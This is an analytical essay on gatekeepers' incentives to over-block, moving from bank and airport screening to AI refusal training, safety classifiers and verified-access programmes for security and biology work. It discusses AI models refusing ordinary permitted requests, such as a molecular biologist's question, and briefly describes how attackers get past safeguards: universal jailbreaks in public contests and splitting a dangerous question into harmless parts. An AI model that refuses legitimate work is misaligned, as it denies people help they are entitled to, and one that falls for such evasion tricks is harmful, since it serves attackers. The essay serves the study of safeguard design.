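Other gatekeepers can use the same idea. A bank could open a doubtful account with a low limit on transfers and raise it after six months. When Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude in 2025, Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so. A trial period works if a wrong approval does little harm during the trial and the gatekeeper learns something from the trial, so it would be useless where all the damage would happen at once.

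### Rationing vetoes

An institution can also limit how often a gatekeeper blocks. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) explains why this can work. It considers people who know something that nobody else can check, such as how strongly they feel about a vote. Anyone can gain by claiming to feel strongly every time. Jackson and Sonnenschein propose grouping many similar decisions and letting each person make each claim only as often as it is expected to be true. Someone who uses a strong claim on a minor vote won't have it for one that matters, so honesty becomes close to the best strategy.

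Suppose a security officer can tell which requests are harmful, but her manager can't. On average, 10 in every 100 are harmful. The officer gets blamed for misses but not for wrongful blocks, so if she has no limit, she blocks all 100. Suppose the manager instead gives her exactly 10 blocks per 100 requests. Each block she uses on a harmless request may let a harmful one through, so she will block the most dangerous requests. The manager never has to find out whether any particular block was wrong.

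She will still make some mistakes, because the number of harmful requests in a batch varies by chance. If there are 13, she has to pass three of them, and if there are seven, she uses her three spare blocks on harmless requests. If harmful requests arrive independently, she will average about 1.2 misses and 1.2 wrongful blocks per 100 requests. In a batch of 10,000 with 1,000 blocks, she will average about 12 of each, or 0.12 per 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, in general, the loss from this kind of rule approaches zero as the number of linked decisions grows.

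The rule depends on knowing how common harmful requests are. If the true share is 20%, a 10% budget will force the officer to pass half of them. Attackers who learn of the budget could use it up by sending many harmful requests. The officer must also rank requests as the public would. If she fears embarrassment more than harm, she will block the requests that would look worst in a newspaper. And if requests arrive one at a time, she may save too many blocks for an emergency, then use them up on harmless people at the end of the year.

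Software companies set a limit on the opposite error, wrongful approvals. The operations staff who keep a website running get the blame when it fails, so they have good reason to resist new releases. Google popularized the "error budget", in which a company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. If the company promises that its site will work 99.9% of the time, the site can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Programmers can release new features until those minutes run out, after which releases stop while the site is made reliable again.

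A veto budget caps the number of blocks, however many harmful requests arrive, while an error budget caps the harm and allows blocking only when the harm has reached an agreed level. An error budget is safer against an unexpected wave of attacks, but it needs failures that are small, frequent and easy to see. It wouldn't work for a laboratory where a single failure could start a pandemic. Teams may also protect their error budget by calling an outage "planned maintenance", so the people who want to release features shouldn't be the ones who measure downtime.

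### One office for both errors

Veto budgets and penalties try to correct gatekeepers who are held responsible only for wrongful approvals. It may be simpler to hold the same office responsible for wrongful blocks too. In many banks, the compliance department is blamed for missing a money launderer, while another department loses the income from a closed account. If the bank judged compliance staff on both missed launderers and lost income, they would have a reason to keep honest charities as customers and to investigate suspicious importers.

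The office needn't bear the full cost of wrongful blocks or wrongful approvals, as long as it bears the same share of both. But it shouldn't earn a share of the profits from everyone it approves. A compliance officer on commission would earn as much from a launderer's fees as from a charity's, and so would have a reason to approve both.

Records of wrongful blocks and of misses also need to be equally good, or the office will concentrate on the error its managers can see. On a platform, the number of successful appeals is a minimum count of wrongful removals, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of confirmed reports about posts left up is a minimum count of misses. But an office that judges its own appeals and reports could reject them all and appear to make no mistakes, so somebody else should decide a random sample of them.

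### When refusing becomes too expensive

If the penalty for a wrongful block is too high, a gatekeeper will stop blocking. Suppose an office loses 500 units through a complaint each time it refuses a harmless request. It loses 1,000 units when it is caught passing a harmful one, but only one such miss in ten is discovered, so its expected loss per miss is 100. The office will then block a request only if it thinks the chance of harm is above 500/600, or about 83%, and will pass one that it thinks is 80% likely to be harmful. It becomes a rubber stamp that still delays every request but blocks almost none.

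Institutions can also grant appeals without properly reviewing them. SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3%. Nearly all the disputed blocks may have been wrong, or the companies may have found it cheaper to give in to angry sellers than to check the products again. At User Rights, platforms backed down at the outset in 35.8% of completed cases. That is a good result if they reviewed their decisions and found mistakes, but not if they only wanted to avoid the paperwork.

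A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a gatekeeper is approving requests without checking them, because if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a good gatekeeper will refuse hardly anyone. Rechecking a random sample of approvals may not reveal careless checking either. If one approval in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor who rechecks 300 has only about a 26% chance of finding a harmful one.

It is more efficient to plant test requests whose correct answers the auditor already knows. Airport security does this by showing screeners images of fake weapons on their scanners. The auditor should plant harmless requests that look suspicious as well as harmful ones, and must be able to cancel any approval before it takes effect. With 100 of each, the results might look like this:

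| Harmful tests blocked | Harmless tests blocked | Likely state of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | It tells the two apart |
| 95 | 90 | It blocks nearly everything suspicious |
| 3 | 2 | It is a rubber stamp |

The tests have to resemble real requests, or reviewers will learn to spot them and take less care with real requests. The auditor should also choose the tests without the gatekeeper's help and keep the dates secret.

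When a harmful test gets through, the auditor has to find out why. Reviewers may have stopped reading requests carefully, as doctors do with constant alerts, or they may have seen the danger but approved the request because refusing was too much trouble. One way to tell which happened is to have reviewers record a private estimate of the risk before they decide, and to promise that their managers will never see it. If the estimates are high for the harmful tests that passed, the institution should make refusing easier. If they are low, that won't help, and the reviewers need fewer requests or better information.

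## Making AI systems count the cost of refusal

A developer can take points away from a language model in training when it refuses a harmless request. In the invented scores used earlier, a needless refusal scored 0.9 and a helpful answer scored 1, so the model did best by refusing anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. Lowering the 0.9 is easy, but a model trained to refuse less may also help more people who mean harm. Each design below is therefore judged by whether it reduced wrongful blocks without increasing misses when somebody was trying hard to get past the safeguards.

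### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training asks the model to guess whether the user means harm, and then either to answer in full or to decline. This works badly when the same words could come from a shopkeeper or a shoplifter. In August 2025 OpenAI described a replacement that it had used for GPT-5, called safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues set it out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During training, the model writes an answer, and graders give it two scores between 0 and 1. The first, s, measures whether the answer keeps to OpenAI's content policy. The second, h, measures how much the answer helps, either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful and safe alternative. The reward is the product:

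reward = h × s

Suppose someone asks how much current it takes to ignite a certain firework compound. With invented scores, three possible answers might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a wiring plan | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| How igniters work in general, and where to find the manufacturer's limits | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

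A bare refusal now scores as badly as a dangerous answer, so the model has an incentive to find the third option. The grader can also judge the answer properly because it can read all of it, whereas nobody can read the user's intentions. The shopkeeper and the shoplifter get the same reply, and the grader only has to decide whether it is acceptable for both.

The free veto can move from the model's training scores to the content policy if the people who write the policy are blamed only for the harmful answers it allows. They can then mark every detailed answer about toxicology as unsafe, and the model will learn to be vague about toxicology.

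Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training. In both comparisons, safe-completion training made models safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. It also made them substantially more helpful, and the unsafe answers they still gave tended to be less harmful.

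Both kinds of error decreased, as the test requires, but these comparisons mostly measure replies to prompts collected in advance. An attacker can split a dangerous question into five harmless ones, and a grader that scores one answer at a time will give each answer full marks.

The reward for safe alternatives could also go wrong. If a sympathetic reply that suggests a lawyer earns 0.6 for helpfulness, a model could learn to give that reply to any awkward request instead of helping. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, which came after the change, rarely helped with the requests about unjust or absurd rules in Pattison and colleagues' test. We would expect this if training had replaced some refusals with polite deflections, although the test can't show that this was the cause.

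### Earlier designs, and a written principle

OpenAI had previously used rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Developers write simple statements about a reply, such as "it contains an apology", "it lectures the user" or "it gives the information requested". Each statement is worth some points. A language model checks which ones are true, and the system adds their points to the ordinary score for helpfulness. If the model refuses too much, developers can change the points for refusing without paying people to judge thousands of new answers.

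Mu and colleagues report a combined score that drops when a model either answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The score was 97.1 with rule-based rewards and 91.7 with human feedback. The weakness of rule-based rewards is that the right rules depend on the kind of request, so the system must first classify whether a request should be refused. If it misclassifies the request, it will consistently reward the wrong behaviour.

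Another design puts a limit on harm and tells the model to be as helpful as it can within the limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from a team at Peking University, trains one program to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and then maximises:

helpfulness − λ × harm

The number λ sets how heavily harm counts against the model, and training adjusts it automatically. It rises when the model's answers are more harmful on average than the limit allows, and falls when they are well within the limit. Once λ has fallen, the model gains almost nothing from being safer still, so a needless refusal only makes it less helpful. Three rounds of this training cut one small model's rate of harmful answers from about half to a few percent on the team's own test prompts.

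However, a limit on average harm is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. A model could stay within the limit by being very careful about insults, which are common, even if it was careless about nerve agents, which hardly anyone asks about.

Anthropic tries to state the cost of refusal in words. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes at length how the model should think and behave. It treats excessive caution as a risk as real as doing harm, and failure to help as usually costly even when justified. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best reply for the whole group. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and help with others even if most senders have bad motives, because they could do little harm with the answer.

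This is the blocking threshold in plain English, and the model has to judge M and B itself. But a principle changes a model only as far as training rewards the model for following it, and it doesn't affect a separate filter in front of the model. Four months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude Opus 4.7 still refused most of the benign requests in RefusalBench, quite possibly because of such a filter.

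### Points for "I don't know"

Most tests of a model's knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model loses nothing by guessing. This is the opposite of a free veto, where a gatekeeper loses nothing by wrongly refusing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose a correction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The question should state a confidence level, t, and a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns this much on average:

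p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero only if p is greater than t. When t is 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. When t is 90%, it loses nine, so the model should stay silent whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The formula for the blocking threshold also gives 10%. Silence forgoes one point (B) when the answer would have been right, and a wrong answer loses nine (M), so B / (B + M) is 1/10.

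Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The older model scores higher under ordinary scoring, but with t at 50%, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4.

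The same algebra applies to safety refusals, where a model could be told to help whenever it is more than, say, 99% sure that the user is harmless. However, the two situations differ in ways that affect how to train for them.

When a model doesn't know the answer, the person asking bears most of the risk of a wrong one, so they can reasonably choose t. They might want a guess for a pub quiz but a very careful answer about a drug dose. When a request is dangerous, the harm falls on other people, so the user can't be allowed to choose t. A trainer can also check whether a factual answer was right, but can rarely find out what a user did with an answer about explosives.

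A wrong date for a battle is worse than no answer, whereas a recipe for a nerve agent is usually more harmful if it is accurate. A model that says "I can't help with that" in both cases leaves the user unable to tell whether to look for a better-informed source or to explain their purpose.

### Telling look-alikes apart

Changing the penalty for refusal changes how risky a request must seem before a model refuses it. But a model that confuses killing a program with killing a person also needs a better estimate of the risk, which several methods published in 2026 are designed to provide.

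Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied what happens inside a model during ordinary safety training. They trained small models to refuse about 1,000 harmful prompts, and the models also began refusing more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A model represents "How do I kill a Python process?" much as it represents a real threat, so training on one also affects how it responds to the other. Early in training, one model became more inclined to refuse even ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

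Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the safety training:

1. Researchers collect 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 500 that really are.
2. They run the prompts through the model and take its internal representation of each one from a middle layer.
3. Training pulls prompts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart, with the hardest push on the pairs that the model confuses most.
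4. Ordinary safety training follows. The lesson "refuse this" now spreads less to the harmless prompts, because the model no longer represents them so similarly.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model picks its words without retraining it. A model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. When Qwen3-8B refused a question about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*, its most likely first word was "I", at 60.8%, as in "I can't". "Sure" had a probability of 0.41%, so a willing answer was possible but very unlikely.

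Adaptive contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each of the first few words, once normally and once with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" The difference between the two sets of probabilities shows which words belong to a refusal. If both runs favor the same word and the normal run gives it a high probability, the method makes refusal words more likely. Otherwise it makes them less likely.

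Models typically learn to refuse from examples that answer a harmful question with an apology followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the apology and kept the reason. A model trained on the full examples refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that it could not help with anything that might cause harm. The model trained only on reasons gave instructions for the balloon, and warned that blowing up a house was illegal and could kill people. Training on the apology seems to teach the model to react to a word, whereas a reason has to address the particular request. Reasons that named the act, such as counterfeiting, worked better than vague ones about "this kind of behavior".

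The table compares each method with the same model without it. The groups used different test prompts, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Method | Model | Harmless look-alikes refused | Misses on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Contrastive refinement | Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Adaptive decoding | Llama3-8B | 32.6% → 16.6% | 0.7% → 0.9% |
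| Adaptive decoding | Gemma2-9B | 41.2% → 33.0% | 0.3% → 0.1% |
| Adaptive decoding | Qwen3-8B | 14.8% → 7.9% | 0.6% → 0.3% |
| Reasons only | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Reasons only | Mistral-7B | 51% → 25% | 0% → 6% |

Wrongful refusals fell in every case, often by half, while the number of harmful requests answered mostly rose a little. That is a good trade for many uses. If 10,000 suspicious-looking requests include 100 harmful ones, contrastive refinement on Qwen2.5-7B would prevent about 3,660 wrongful refusals and let through one more harmful request. Most people would accept that for advice on picking locks, but not for advice on smallpox, where a single harmful answer could do far more damage.

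The averages can also hide a rise in misses. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, adaptive decoding raised the share that Llama3-8B failed to refuse from 1.2% to 2.7%, while its results on the other two sets stayed perfect or improved. Attackers could also exploit the design, because it suppresses refusals whenever the model isn't confident that it should refuse, and jailbreaks are meant to reduce that confidence.

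Kim and Kim come closest to passing the test, because they also tried four collections of prompts designed to be hard to refuse, some of them in jailbreak style. On these, Llama's average failure rate was 21% with the full examples and 20% with reasons only, and Mistral's went from 16% to 15%. The rise in misses on simple prompts therefore did not carry over to the harder ones. But these prompts are fixed, and an attacker who fails with one wording can try another. Llama also failed on about a fifth of these ready-made prompts, so it was not much of an obstacle in either case.

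All the models in the table are small. The methods also have side effects. Contrastive refinement made Llama-3-8B slightly worse at answering general knowledge questions, and a judge preferred the refined model's answers to the ordinary model's only 46% of the time.

### A cap on wrongful refusals

A developer can also decide in advance how many wrongful refusals to accept, and look for the best protection within that limit. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, do this for models that refuse too little. They find the parameters that matter most for refusing a certain kind of request, usually under 5% of the total, and edit only those. They then strengthen the edit to make the model refuse as many harmful requests as possible while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones, or 15% for health and legal questions.

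On requests about crime, the unedited Gemma-3-4B refused 34.8% of the harmful prompts and 1.4% of the harmless ones. The edit raised these rates to 90.8% and 2.8%. A common alternative, which pushes the whole model towards refusal each time it answers, refused 90.2% of the harmful prompts but also 68.0% of the harmless ones. The edit also seems to work on prompts with trickier wording. After the same kind of edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, up from 32.0%.

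The edit doesn't strictly pass the test, because wrongful refusals rose slightly in these examples, but it added a lot of protection. The cap also shows where the model can't distinguish requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. For health questions, one edited model refused only 14.2% of the prompts it was meant to refuse. Without a cap, the developer could have raised that figure, but the same confusion would have led the model to refuse many more harmless patients.

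Anthropic applied the same idea to safety classifiers, using real traffic. Almost everything ordinary users send is harmless, so if a classifier blocks one request in 1,000 of a large random sample, nearly all of those blocks are wrongful. The developer can therefore estimate the wrongful-block rate without judging each user's intent, which solves much of the problem of unseen errors. The developer decides what rate of wrongful blocks to allow, sets the threshold to match, and then works on reducing the number of harmful requests that get through. Unlike a veto budget that a gatekeeper can use up, a threshold set this way keeps blocking when attacks surge.

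*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which was trained on examples based on written rules, as Fable's classifiers later were. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the second.

| Version | Extra refusals on real traffic | Extra computing cost | Tests by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Too many for a public product | High | Over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak |
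| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% | Success of automated attacks cut from 86% to 4.4%; one universal jailbreak in a public contest |
| Second generation, 2026 | 0.05% of requests | About 1% | Over 1,700 hours, one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak |

The first two rows describe different versions of the system, so their results should not be combined. The 3,000 hours of failed attacks were on a prototype that blocked far too much, and the low refusal rate belongs to a later version. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the later version in February 2025, four people got past its defenses on all eight questions within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So the first set of changes cut wrongful blocks but did not clearly keep out determined attackers.

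The second-generation system blocked far fewer requests than its predecessor and held up well against people who were paid to break it. Two changes explain most of these results. The new classifier reads the user's request and the model's reply together, so it can recognise a harmless-looking answer to a disguised question. The system also works in two stages. The first is a check that takes very little computation. It uses the model's internal activity to screen every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. This first check can be sensitive enough to flag some harmless exchanges, because a false alarm uses only a little computing time and the user never notices.

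This is the best evidence in this area that a gatekeeper can reduce both errors at once, but it comes from Anthropic's own tests and covers a narrow range of dangerous subjects. An average over all traffic can also hide a heavy burden on one field, as it could with Fable. A separate allowance for each profession would prevent this.

The allowance is also a target that the company sets for itself and can drop. For example, a few months after the second paper, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, though that may have been the right decision.

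### Checking the person

All these methods depend on wording, which may be the same for a vaccine researcher and a weapons designer. Verified access means looser blocking for users whose identity and purpose have been checked. It can reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful approvals because it gives the gatekeeper information that the wording doesn't.

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, so the threshold for refusing is about a 0.01% chance of harmful intent. If one in 1,000 strangers who ask for help with a software exploit means harm, the model should refuse them all. If checks reduce that to one in 100,000, it should help everyone who passes. But the people who pass often get a stronger model as well. If that makes each miss ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.001%, which equals the share of verified users who mean harm, so helping them and refusing them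 are about equally good.

Anthropic's August update to Fable left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked for the general public. Anthropic now sends professionals in these fields to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to that model as limited to vetted organisations. When Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, it vetted them by hand, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

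The rules for security work are more detailed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
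| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and the higher tiers ask for evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. While an organisation waits for a higher tier, it gets access to any lower tier it already qualifies for, which makes the delay less harmful. The lowest tier covers the kind of work that commercial models refused to do for Hugging Face during the attack in July.

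OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) and now runs it under the name Daybreak. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Red does the same on the stronger Astra and also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and the models will still refuse some requests at either level.

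### Researchers without an institution

Checks of this kind are easiest for people with an employer who can vouch for them. Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for the Defense tier but not for the tier that covers writing exploits, even though bug bounty hunters may have to show that a flaw is exploitable to get paid. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, so a talented newcomer has to wait.

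Access is stricter in biology, where OpenAI limits its programme to "institutionally authorized" research. On a help page, OpenAI describes access for select institutions that have service agreements with it, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

There is a reasonable defence of this, since an institution has a safety committee, a reputation and a laboratory that someone can inspect, and a person working alone may have none of them. Checking 10,000 individuals also takes much more work than checking 100 universities. But some of the excluded researchers carry on working. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes what two of them did in September. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps to remove human DNA from patients' samples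 so that laboratories can look for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered, and Quick gave their best reports 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's report took under four minutes and cost five cents, about twice the cost of Opus 5.5's refusal.

This was one question with one marker, so it is weak evidence about the models in general. On this question, though, the block protected nobody, because the price of a sweet bought a better answer than Anthropic's previous model could give. Verified access would have helped Quick only if applying were easier than switching, which it rarely will be for a single question.

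### Stolen keys and bad insiders

A verified account is valuable to a criminal because it lets them skip the checks. In the example above, one verified user in 100,000 meant harm. If thieves also took over one account in 10,000 and used it as much as its owner had, the chance that a request was harmful would rise from 0.001% to 0.011%. That is above the original threshold of 0.01%, so even this little theft would undo the argument for looser blocking.

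This explains the emphasis on security keys. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to get one, and a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count, because a thief might be able to copy it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check and bank-style customer checks. Anthropic makes Defense users replace their programs' digital sign-in keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived ones on 15 December. By 2025 it was also paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

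None of this stops an approved user who has bad intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician and journalist Céline Gounder discusses the five cases and points out that no law required Anthropic to act. A scientist's qualifications are evidence that a question about a virus is part of their job, but a weapons programme would look for the same qualifications when hiring.

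So a company has to keep monitoring users after granting them access. Anthropic requires most members of its security programme to let it keep records of their conversations, which it can search for misuse. Many users can reasonably accept this trade, but it is hard for a security team whose conversations contain a client's secrets. Some organisations can get an exemption.

### A new gate with its own veto

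Whoever reviews applications for verified access is a gatekeeper too. Approving a spy would be a scandal, while rejecting an honest researcher loses the company one subscription and perhaps prompts an angry post. Verified access can therefore move over-blocking from chats to applications, where fewer people will see it.

This could happen under OpenAI's rules. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details about the checks behind it. The company also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised and told people to apply again, with no guarantee that they would regain access. One criterion in an earlier OpenAI guide is the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large company can demonstrate more easily than a student.

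A company has reason to keep its checks secret, because knowing why a fake passport failed would help a forger. But it could tell people which requirement they had not met without explaining how it found out. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and keep any lower tier they qualify for. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A researcher in the middle of a project would want somebody outside the company to review that decision.

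Verified access clearly reduces wrongful blocks for those who get in. Whether it passes the other half of the test depends on how many forged or stolen identities get through and how much harm approved accounts do. A company could test the application process as airports test their screeners, by hiring some people to apply under false identities and others with unusual careers to apply honestly.
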